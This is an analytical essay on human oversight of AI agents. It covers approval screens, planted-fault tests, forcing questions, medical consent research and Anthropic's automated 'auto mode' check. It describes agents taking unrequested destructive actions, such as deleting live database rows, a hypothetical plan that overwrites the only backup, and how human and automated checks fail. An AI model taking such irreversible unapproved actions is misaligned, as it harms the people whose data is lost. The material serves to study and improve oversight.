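Evidence on consent forms rewritten by language models is weaker, because researchers have rarely tested the people who read them. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert et al., 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent. The ten that examined AI-written documents assessed qualities such as readability, accuracy and completeness, but did not test whether patients could answer questions about the documents. In another trial in the review, patients who could ask GPT-3 questions about a heart examination understood its risks better than those who had only a doctor's usual explanation. That result supports letting people ask questions, but it is not evidence for shortening the text.

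*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which over 80% of participants reported better understanding after reading GPT-4's summaries of cancer trials. The survey measured perceived understanding, which differed little between the three forms that Emanuel and colleagues tested.

Simplifying a text can also remove something important. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery. A language model shortened the sentences and improved two readability scores, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. A model asked to simplify the dental plan might change "patients with no visit in five years" to "inactive patients". The new wording is easier to read but hides the five-year rule, which would lead an attentive manager to ask how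 the agent knows about visits. Someone should check every simplified plan against the list of material facts.

### A new approval screen for the dental plan

The evidence favours a screen that shows the plan's consequences first, lets the manager check them, and keeps the steps available underneath. Suppose the practice has 8,700 patients at three branches, and the third is the one that kept its visits on paper. The new screen for the original plan could look like this.

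| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Records to be deleted | 1,240 of 8,700 records: 290 of 4,100 at the first branch, 250 of 3,900 at the second and 700 of 700 at the third |
| Sample | Five of these records from each branch, chosen at random, with each patient's name, last logged visit and the date staff last edited the record; a link to the full list |
| What cannot be undone | The emails, once the agent sends them; the deletions, once step 4 starts to replace the billing company's older copy |
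| Assumption | A patient with no logged visit in five years has not visited in five years. **Not checked** |
| Steps | The original four steps, each with a link to the records it affects |

Seeing that the plan removes every patient at one branch should make even a manager who has forgotten the paper files stop and ask why, whereas a total of 1,240 deletions looks routine. The sample then gives them names to check with the branch. The assumption has no green tick because the agent has applied the rule about visits without testing whether it is right.

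Software should count the records directly from the database, since the agent's own summary may be wrong. The billing company has to confirm what happens to its older copy. If nobody has asked the company, the screen should show "unknown" in that row.

The sample can reveal common problems but will often miss rare ones. If 2% of the records to be deleted at each branch belonged to current patients, the 15-record sample would include at least one such record only about 26% of the time. The manager would also have to recognise that patient. A search for contradictory evidence, such as a recent edit to the record or a future appointment, could find more of these cases than a larger sample.

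The agent should ask again just before step 4, showing the records it has deleted. The manager could then compare them with the approved list while the practice can still recover them. This second request covers only one step, so it can be short.

### Testing the new screen

This design has an unfair advantage because we already know about the paper branch. If the missing visits had belonged to one dentist who worked at all three branches, the totals for each branch might have looked normal. A fair test needs faults the designer did not have in mind.

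The tester can use the planted-fault method and randomly assign approvers to one of three versions:

1. The original four-step plan.
2. The same plan with the missing facts added in ordinary sentences.
3. The new screen.

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the added information, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the layout. Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to separate these effects. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) could not separate the effects of a simpler display, repetition and enforced pacing because it tested them together in one version.

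Each group should see the same mixture of sound and faulty plans. The new screen would reveal some of the faults, such as an unusually large number of deletions at one branch, but not others, such as an instruction to merge the records of a father and son who share a name and address. If the new screen improves the catch rate only for the first kind, it may be drawing attention away from the rest of the plan. A few screens should also contain a mistake, such as showing permanent deletions as recoverable, to test whether approvers follow the links or trust the display.

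After each decision, the tester asks the approver about the material facts and records their confidence. The new screen works if it raises both comprehension and sensitivity (*d′*), not just the catch rate. If people who miss a fault are more confident than they were with the old plan, the new screen has the same problem seen in the third Microsoft study.

Detecting an increase in the catch rate from 40% to 60% would take about 95 independent judgements of faulty plans for each version, and a smaller improvement would take many more. A company that sells the agent to dental practices could run this test. It should repeat the test after approvers have used the new screen for several weeks, in case they have stopped noticing the numbers.

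## Changing what the approver has to do

The new screen for the dental plan would show that the agent is about to delete every record at one branch, but the manager could still press "approve" without looking. Some designers therefore make approvers do something first, such as answer a question, explain the plan, wait, or get a colleague's agreement. These steps come before the decision because they are meant to influence it, unlike a quiz that only measures understanding.

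Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for steps that interrupt a person's first impression. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way. For agent plans, one example is a forcing question, which the approver must answer before they can approve.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the approach to decisions made with AI. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which showed the suggestion only on request, after the person had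 given their own answer, or after a 30-second wait.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its answer immediately. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater distrust of the AI in general.

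People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chose a check by asking staff which they preferred might choose a weak one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to get the whole replacement right, but both they and people who enjoy it less improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove.

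The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The 30-second wait came before the suggestion, which gave people time to form their own view. Disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds after the plan appears might not have the same effect, since the manager could spend the time answering email. Asking the manager for a prediction before showing the plan is closer to what the experiment tested. A manager who expects the agent to delete about 500 records and then sees 1,240 in the plan has a reason to look more closely.

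### Forcing questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, participants answered one of two kinds of question, both kinds, or none.

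The assumptions question asked participants to choose a step and say what the AI had taken for granted, by picking an option or writing their own answer. The what-if question asked which step was most critical and what would happen if it changed or failed. Neither question had a right answer, so the replies didn't measure understanding.

For the dental plan, an assumptions question about the third step might lead the manager to write, "It assumes that every visit is in the database." With a what-if question, the manager could miss the problem by deciding that merging the duplicates was the critical step.

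The researchers counted a participant as overrelying if they accepted a faulty plan or draft. The assumptions group overrelied least and the what-if group most, a significant difference (*p* = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The significant result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated 285 judgements by 95 people as if each came from a different person.

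A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, seems to contradict the first. It covers accuracy on all five tasks, including the two without faults.

| Questions asked | Rank in the unadjusted data (1 = most accurate) | Accuracy reported by the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| None | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% |

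In the model, the assumptions group's odds of judging the work accurately were less than half those of the group that got no questions (odds ratio 0.45). The paper describes these results as consistent with the unadjusted ones, but the order is exactly reversed. The effect of the tasks is also reversed, with faulty plans easier to judge than sound ones in the model.

One possible explanation is that the model predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. The odds ratio would then mean that the assumptions questions more than halved the odds of a mistake. The paper does not say this, and its significance tests also conflict. The appendix gives *p* = 0.002 for the odds ratio between the assumptions group and the group with no questions, but *p* = 0.33 in a second comparison of the same groups.

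Until someone reanalyses the data, the safest conclusion is that people did better with assumptions questions than with what-if questions. The study doesn't establish whether either is better than asking nothing. It may also have underestimated the benefit of the questions, because the group without forcing questions still had to rate the work twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

According to the paper's summary, people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly. People who answered both kinds gave higher ratings than either of the other groups, but they did not overrely significantly less. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions questions and four preferred the what-if questions.

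Ghosh and colleagues had a language model write the options for the assumptions questions. An agent with no information about the paper branch could not list it as an option, so an organisation should have someone who knows the data write or check the questions.

### When a required answer adds nothing

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots with 150 people. Participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer their choices. Without warnings, they followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. Requiring a response had no detectable benefit,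 though the study was too small to show that it did harm.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In another study they cite, people judged claims better when an AI system presented its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation. An organisation therefore can't assume that a compulsory question will help, and needs to test the one it plans to use.

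### Discussion, quizzes and teach-back in medicine

Medical researchers have tested similar checks for decades. In a 2004 review of consent to research, Flory and Emanuel concluded that spending more time talking one-to-one with participants seemed to improve understanding the most. Videos and better forms had only limited success.

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding, all tested in randomised trials. Three of the six attempts that used extended discussions significantly improved understanding. In one, an extra telephone call from a cancer nurse raised the average score from 66% to 83%. The review also found a benefit from extended discussion when it combined results, but it reports the effect as 0.53 standard deviations in the summary and 1.03 in the main text.

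Only one of the three trials of quizzes with feedback showed a significant improvement. In that trial, older volunteers repeated a quiz up to three times if they made mistakes, and scored 89%, compared with 69% for the control group. The other two trials had 24 and 32 participants, and their gains of about ten percentage points could have been due to chance. Nishimura and colleagues also criticise a common design in this field, in which only people who fail the first quiz take another. Without a randomised comparison, such a study can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of retaking the test.

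A newer review of consent to treatment, *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020), found that interactive methods seemed to work best, particularly those with quizzes and feedback or teach-back. However, 44% of the 52 studies had a high risk of bias.

When the aim is to improve understanding, teach-back continues after the person's explanation. The systematic review *Teach-back* defines a procedure in which the educator clears up any misunderstanding and then checks again. The manager would explain which patients will lose their records, someone who knows the database would correct any mistake, and the manager would explain again.

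*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) studied 483 patients leaving an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. Patients in the first months received the usual explanation from a doctor. For later patients, a nurse added teach-back about the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and symptoms that should bring them back. The teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds.

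| Patients with a gap in understanding | Usual explanation | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| At discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| Two to four days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |

The two groups attended at different times, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Teach-back also could not make up for information that nobody had given. Doctors discussed the symptoms that should prompt a return with only 63% of patients, and the researchers did not test the rest on that topic. Similarly, a manager could explain the dental plan perfectly and satisfy a checker who had seen only the plan, without either of them thinking of the paper branch.

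Evidence from surgery is thinner. A small study, *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, found better understanding of risks and benefits without a burdensome increase in visit length. Even so, *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a survey in which only 17% of trainee doctors said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

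### Whether the gains last and spread

In Delft, the advantage of teach-back shrank from 37 percentage points to 19 within four days. Ten of the studies that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed measured both immediate understanding and later memory, and in those, neither discussion nor quizzes with feedback significantly improved memory. One trial that measured only memory did find that a quiz with feedback improved it.

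Forgetting matters less for an approver who decides immediately than for a patient who must recognise a dangerous symptom next week. It matters more if the agent works for several days and the approver has to notice when it departs from the plan, or if the approver will review a similar plan next month and nobody intends to repeat the check.

There is less evidence that the gains extend beyond the tested items. Mahajan and colleagues tested patients on the same four topics they had just explained to the nurse, so the results can't show whether teach-back helped them understand anything else, such as what to do if they missed a dose.

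To test whether teach-back on one part of a plan helps managers understand the rest, a tester could use it for the deletions and then ask about both the deletions and the emails. A randomly chosen group of managers would answer the same questions without teach-back. If the teach-back group did better only on the deletions, an organisation would need to use teach-back for every important fact.

### Warnings, typed confirmations and delays

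Researchers who study security warnings have tried to make the important information harder to ignore. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe work by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues on "attractors", which draw attention to the key fact and briefly block a risky action. People who saw them were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. If only 10% of people would otherwise have made an informed decision, tripling that rate would still leave 70% who didn't.

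People pay less attention to warnings as they see them repeatedly. Vance and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance slows this habituation but does not prevent it. Attention may decline quickly, since Anthropic's testers blocked a much smaller share of dangerous commands late in a single session than early in it.

In another study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task. An agent that needs approval for a deletion could wait to ask until the manager has finished with a patient, provided that nothing urgent depends on the deletion.

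Typed confirmations are a common way to slow people down before a deletion. Typing "DELETE" shows that the click was not an accident, but it requires no knowledge of the plan and soon becomes a habit. Typing the number of records at least requires the manager to find a figure that changes from plan to plan, but the manager can still copy "1,240" without asking whose records they are. A more useful confirmation would ask which branch will lose the largest share of its records, because finding the answer would lead the manager to the problem.

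Longer delays give people time to consult others, which could help if the manager uses the time to call the paper branch. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises an early review, which found that patients given more information and more time to reflect tended to consent less often. A similar fall in approvals would not show that managers were catching more faults, because they might also be rejecting more plans that were sound.

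### A second approver

Another option is to require two people to approve the plan. If each catches 40% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 64%, since both miss a fault only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If each also rejects 5% of sound plans, the pair will reject nearly 10%.

Two people with the same gap in their knowledge will do worse than this. Anthropic's data show the same problem with a person and an automated check. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, but they would have stopped about 16 if their decisions had been unrelated to the check's.

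The second approver should therefore know something that the first does not. For the dental plan, a receptionist from the paper branch would be more useful than another manager from head office. The second approver should also record a decision before seeing the first approver's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and a colleague's decision could have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person overseeing the system should not benefit from approval. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing the billing project, for example, has a reason not to look for problems.

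### What the checks cost

Teach-back took about two minutes in Delft. A two-minute check would add 3 hours 20 minutes a day if applied to 100 permission prompts, but only six minutes if applied to three plans. Even a 30-second delay on each of the 100 prompts would add 50 minutes.

The organisation can also estimate how much time it spends for each additional fault it catches:

minutes per additional fault caught = minutes per check / (share of items that are faulty × increase in catch rate)

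Suppose a check takes two minutes per plan and raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points. Each additional catch then takes 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours) if 1% of plans are faulty, or 100 minutes if 10% are. Spending 100 minutes would be well worth it to prevent the permanent loss of 700 patients' records, but far too long to prevent a badly named file. The calculation leaves out the time people spend on false alarms, which a check may also increase.

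These figures are a reason to check whole plans and the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage. If software can reliably identify three such actions among the 100 prompts, checking only those also takes six minutes. The manager then sees the question rarely enough that they may still pay attention to it.

### Learning to pass the check

The main objection to all these designs is that people will learn to pass the check without understanding the plan, just as they learned to click "approve". A manager who has to name the plan's main assumption every week may start writing "that the data is complete" without looking at the plan. Others may copy a colleague's answer or ask the agent for one. The organisation's approval records would then look more impressive even though approvers understood the plans no better than before.

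People can also use a check to help themselves understand. In Ahmad (2026), *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, a student described rewriting AI-generated code to make sure they understood it before using it. Nobody had imposed this rule, so the student had no reason to fake the result. An employee who has to pass a check before continuing their work may only want to get it done.

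Mitchell and colleagues raise a related concern about monitoring approvers, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An organisation that rewards managers for correct answers should expect more correct answers, whether or not the managers understand more.

Changing the questions makes memorised answers less useful. The tester can draw questions from a large pool and vary the branch, the date and the step. The tester should also keep some questions out of everyday use, to compare performance on familiar and new ones. Planted faults are a separate test, because the manager has to notice a problem without a question that points to it.

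| What approvers have learned | Familiar questions | New questions | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | Scores rise | No improvement | No improvement |
| The topics in the question pool | Scores rise | Scores rise on those topics only | Catch rate rises for those topics only |
| To examine plans more carefully | Scores rise | Scores rise across topics | Catch rate rises across topics |

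Suppose after three months managers answer 95% of the familiar questions correctly, up from 60%, but still answer only 60% of new ones correctly and still catch only 40% of planted faults. Then they have just learned the answers to the familiar questions, and the check is wasting their time.

Managers could still have improved on all three measures because of their three months' experience with the agent. The organisation can test this by randomly assigning some managers to work without the forcing questions while giving everyone the same planted faults. It should also compare false alarm rates, since the questions may only have made managers more nervous.

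## Deciding how much understanding is enough

An organisation that tests its approvers has to decide what result is good enough. Requiring perfect understanding of every plan would stop most work, while accepting any result would make testing pointless. Similarly, medical ethicists have argued for decades about whether a patient's consent to research is valid if the patient did not understand what the researchers told them.

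### The dispute over consent without understanding

On the standard view, people must understand everything that researchers have a duty to tell them, or their consent is invalid. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, find versions of this view in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and most scholarly work on consent. They point out that, because so many participants misunderstand their trials, this view would require much clinical research to stop until researchers could screen those people out, a step that hardly anyone has called for.

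Sreenivasan, a prominent critic of the standard view, argues in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007) that the view mistakes an ideal for a minimum standard, makes researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and would end many otherwise ethical studies. He first made the case in a 2003 article with the same title. As Bromwich reconstructs his reasoning in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (2014), understanding matters because it lets people protect their own interests. But if an independent committee has approved a trial whose likely benefits to participants outweigh the risks, even ignoring its value to science, joining is in a participant's medical interest whether or not they understand the risks.

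Bromwich replies that very few trials meet this condition. Even a trial of two established treatments usually requires extra blood tests, scans or biopsies, which add risk without helping the participant. If a trial adds no such procedures, participants who believe their care is designed for their benefit are correct, so there is no misunderstanding to excuse. Sreenivasan also suggested treating an ignorant "yes" the same as an ignorant "no". Bromwich answers that people who refuse out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged them by intruding on their bodies.

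Sreenivasan offered a different argument in a later University of Oxford talk, *Waiver or Understanding*. Many jurisdictions let people decline some of the information and still give consent. A terminally ill patient, for example, might not want to hear the details of a trial's risks for fear of losing their nerve. If the patient can decline those details and still validly join, understanding them cannot be a condition of valid consent.

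Millum and Bromwich separate what researchers must disclose from what participants must understand. They compare two researchers who don't mention a drug's risk to their participants, one because he doesn't know about it and the other because he chooses to withhold it. Both participants understand the same facts, yet only the first one's consent seems valid. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to stop researchers from controlling people's decisions by withholding information. Participants need to understand only that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are permitting. They don't need to know the risks or the purpose, just as someone can lend a car without knowing why the borrower wants it.

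This is only the minimum for valid consent. Millum and Bromwich also think researchers have a duty to help people decide well, and that this duty grows with the stakes. They imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an early trial of a brain implant. Billy may know enough to give valid consent, but they still think it would be wrong to enrol him if he probably doesn't understand the serious risks. They suggest that researchers should sometimes test understanding in cases like his.

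Other philosophers give understanding a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a researcher who has described a risk clearly and honestly still seems to have a duty to try again if the participant misunderstands it. Preventing deception can't explain that duty, since the researcher hasn't deceived anyone. Another position is that consent can be valid when people know that their understanding is poor and suspend judgment about what they don't know.

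### What carries over to an approver

The manager's approval of the dental plan may well be valid on Millum and Bromwich's minimal account, because the manager knew that "approve" authorised the plan, how to reject it, and that the agent would delete records with no visit in five years. Faden and Beauchamp, who require substantial understanding, would probably disagree. Even if the approval was valid, it gave the agent only the practice's permission, and nobody asked the patients who would lose their treatment histories.

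A patient can decline information or take a poorly understood risk because the risk is to their own body. The manager can't do the same with other people's records, so Sreenivasan's argument about declining information doesn't reduce how much approvers need to understand. In this respect the manager is more like the researcher than the participant. Millum and Bromwich hold that researchers have a professional duty to keep up with their field, and that one who hasn't heard of a widely published risk has failed in that duty, even if the participant's consent is valid. A manager who never asks how the branches record visits fails in a similar way.

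Sreenivasan's earlier argument applies better here. If a reliable backup already protects the patients, the manager's ignorance is less dangerous. Bromwich's objection also applies, because the backup has to protect against the actual danger, and a copy that the agent overwrites in the next step doesn't.

A company that builds agents can be in the position of either researcher. If its agent had no way of knowing about the paper branch, the company has hidden nothing. But if the company knew that the last step would overwrite the older copy and left this out so that people would approve faster, the approval would be suspect even if the manager understood every word on the screen.

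People also need to know what they don't understand. A manager who isn't sure what will happen to the older copy can phone the billing company, but one who is wrongly certain that it will survive has no reason to. A test should therefore record "unsure" separately from a wrong answer and treat a confident mistake as more serious.

### What the law looks for

In American contract law, terms can bind people who never read them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce licence terms that users could see only by scrolling below the download button. Courts have since looked for reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an unambiguous sign of assent. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a woman had bought a subscription through a series of web pages. The Ninth Circuit held that the early pages did not make the terms conspicuous enough, and that she did nothing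 on the later ones that clearly signalled agreement. It likewise found in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025) that users of another website had formed no contract.

Whether a court enforces terms can depend on small design details. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, describes a March 2025 decision by a different appeals court that enforced terms with an arguably less conspicuous notice. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) discusses a later case about ClassPass's 2019 sign-up screen. That court distinguished *Chabolla* partly because the screen had a clear heading and the customer clicked a button after seeing a link to the terms. An approval screen with a visible plan and a clearly labelled button could pass the same test even if the manager didn't understand the plan.

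Medical law places more weight on what patients learn, but it mainly regulates what doctors tell them. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should focus less on technical disclosure rules and require doctors to make sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for disclosure: what doctors usually mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what the particular patient would find relevant. The definition of a material fact for agent plans follows the reasonable-patient standard. A standard based on the individual would require more explanation in a plan shown to a manager who started last week and has never heard of the paper branch.

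Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding. People assigned to oversee "high-risk" AI systems must be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duties, overseers must also be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to overreliance and override the system. An organisation has to enable this understanding, but enabling it does not prove that overseers have it. A person can also know an agent's general limitations and still misunderstand a particular plan.

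These requirements do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027 and lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses covered. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the date for high-risk systems built into products as 2 August 2028. The rules would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that tidies a billing database.

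### Setting the bar by the stakes

Consent rules already vary with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that American regulations waive the information requirement for some research with no more than minimal risk, while risky or life-changing procedures call for fuller consent. An organisation can likewise require fuller understanding from people approving riskier agent plans.

| Possible harm | Example at the dental practice | What the approver must show |
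|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Marking possible duplicates for staff to check | Nothing; the agent goes ahead and logs the action |
| Costly, but recoverable | Merging duplicates that staff could separate again with a few days' work | The key facts: whom it affects, what undoing it would cost, and how long that will remain possible |
| Serious and permanent | Deleting records and overwriting the only other copy | Every material fact, plus a recent pass on planted faults in similar plans |

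Reversibility can't be the only criterion, because no email can be reliably unsent, but some can do much more harm than others. An email asking for a new address usually does little harm, so the practice could put it in the middle category. One that might send details of a patient's treatment to a stranger belongs in the strictest category.

An action is reversible only if someone will notice the mistake in time. If the practice keeps backups for 30 days, they won't help a patient who returns after six months to find no record. Whoever sets the categories should also consider the steps together, since the deletions were recoverable until the agent overwrote the copy. That person shouldn't rely on the agent's risk assessment, because the agent had no information about the paper branch.

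### Why an average score is not enough

An average score can hide the fact that people missed something critical. Suppose 100 managers answer questions on five material facts about a plan. All of them know four of the facts, but only half know that the deletions are permanent. The average score is 90%, yet 50 managers could approve a permanent loss without realising it. The same problem arises with one person's score, because a manager who gets nine facts out of ten right may have missed the one that was reason to stop the plan.

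The organisation should therefore identify the critical facts and require approvers to know every one of them. Knowing more about the rest of the plan should not make up for missing a critical fact. Under this rule, a careless slip can fail someone who understands the whole plan. If that person slips on 5% of questions, they have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one of eight questions wrong. A follow-up question after each wrong answer can help distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding.

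The organisation should also set the bar before seeing any scores. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts what people must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The panel agreed on a list, but a third of potential participants still didn't understand everything on it after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who had missed them. To avoid calling facts critical and then excusing people who miss them, the organisation can ask of each fact, "Would we stop someone who didn't know this from approving the plan?" If not, the fact doesn't belong on the list of critical facts.

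### How many planted faults an approver must catch

For the strictest category, the organisation also has to decide what counts as passing a planted-fault test. If an approver misses a share *m* of faults, their chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the organisation needs a run so long that someone who missed 5% of faults would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

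0.95*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05

The left-hand side is 5.1% for 58 faults and 4.8% for 59, so the approver must catch 59 in a row. If the organisation decides in advance to allow one miss, the approver must catch at least 92 of 93 faults.

| Miss rate to rule out | Catches in a row needed | Chance of passing for someone who misses 1% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 87% |
| 10% or more | 29 | 75% |
| 5% or more | 59 | 55% |
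| 1% or more | 299 | 5% |

An excellent approver has only a slightly better than even chance of passing the 59-fault test. Someone who caught 76% of faults, as the best-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' study did, would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance.

The calculation assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones and that each catch is independent of the others. Fifty-nine catches of the same overwriting fault would not measure how well the manager spots a bad merge. The organisation also needs to set a limit on false alarms, as in any planted-fault test.

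If planted faults make up 1% of plans, an approver must judge 5,900 plans to see 59 faults. A group of managers could judge that many together, but the result would describe the group and could hide one weak member. A test with more frequent faults would be quicker but would probably overstate everyday performance. A small practice will therefore never know that its manager misses fewer than 5% of faults. It could settle for 14 catches in a row and keep last month's copy for a year to limit the damage from a miss. Keeping the copy would also move the deletions from the strictest category to the middle one.

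### When approvers fall short

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses a planted fault should be given a break, different duties or retraining. The best response depends on the person and the fault they missed.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvers miss the same fact | The plan leaves it out or hides it | Correct the plan and test again |
| One approver misses facts that colleagues know | Lack of knowledge about the data or the agent | Train the approver, or send these plans to someone else |
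| Catch rates fall during a session | Fatigue or habituation | Ask less often, and add breaks or rotate staff |
| Approvers can explain the fault but accept the plan | Pressure to finish, or a different view of the risk | Ask why, and remove any reward for approving |
| Approvers still fall short after these changes | The task is too hard to check this way | Make the action reversible, add an independent check or forbid it |

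Until the problem is solved, the agent should not take serious, permanent actions on that person's approval alone. Someone should also recheck the real plans the person has already approved, since a manager who misses a planted overwriting step may have missed a real one earlier.

### Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions

Anthropic chose to replace most human approvals with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In August 2026 the company made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Besides its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic cites evidence from real use, which may be more relevant to everyday work.

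Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had consented to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live company database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The difference persisted at every severity level tested.

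These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk in an ordinary session. That risk also depends on how often the safety system flags each kind of session, which Anthropic has not published. The flagging rates below are invented to show why the rate matters.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 (1%) | 3,000 (3%) |
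| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode looks safer among flagged sessions but has more serious harm overall. If the system flagged 1% of both kinds of session, auto mode would have 24 harmful sessions and manual approval 63. Auto mode would have more only if the system flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions. That may be unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out, and they exclude any harm in sessions the system failed to flag.

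The people using each mode may also have differed, since users were not randomly assigned. Those working on live company systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would give manual sessions more opportunities for serious harm. But auto mode lets the agent work for longer, so each auto session may contain more chances for something to go wrong. Many users also have standing rules that let commands run without a prompt. If Anthropic counted their sessions as manual approval, some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone being asked to approve them.

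Using a model as the grader made it possible to assess many sessions consistently, but it adds another uncertainty. A grader with the same blind spots as the automated check would miss the same harmful actions, making auto mode look safer than it is. It might also be unclear whether approving a prompt counts as explicitly asking for the action, a problem that arises mainly in manual sessions. People could check the model's grades by grading a random sample themselves, without knowing which mode produced each session, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Without the number of sessions, readers also can't calculate a confidence interval.

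The result still points in the same direction as the controlled experiment, where selection was not a problem, so auto mode probably prevents more dangerous commands than routine clicking does. To measure the difference in real use, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to a mode and count serious harms per 10,000 sessions, whether or not they were flagged.

### Whether to replace human approval

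Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an automated check that prevents more harm than a distracted person does is an improvement, even though it doesn't improve the person's understanding.

Some large companies now question repeated human approval. In an article in The Next Web, a technology news site, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security says that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and soon a poor one. Amazon instead limits what each agent can do, adds narrower permissions for each task, and holds the person who deployed the agent responsible for the results. None of these measures is foolproof, according to the article, and holding someone responsible after an agent deletes a record doesn't restore it.

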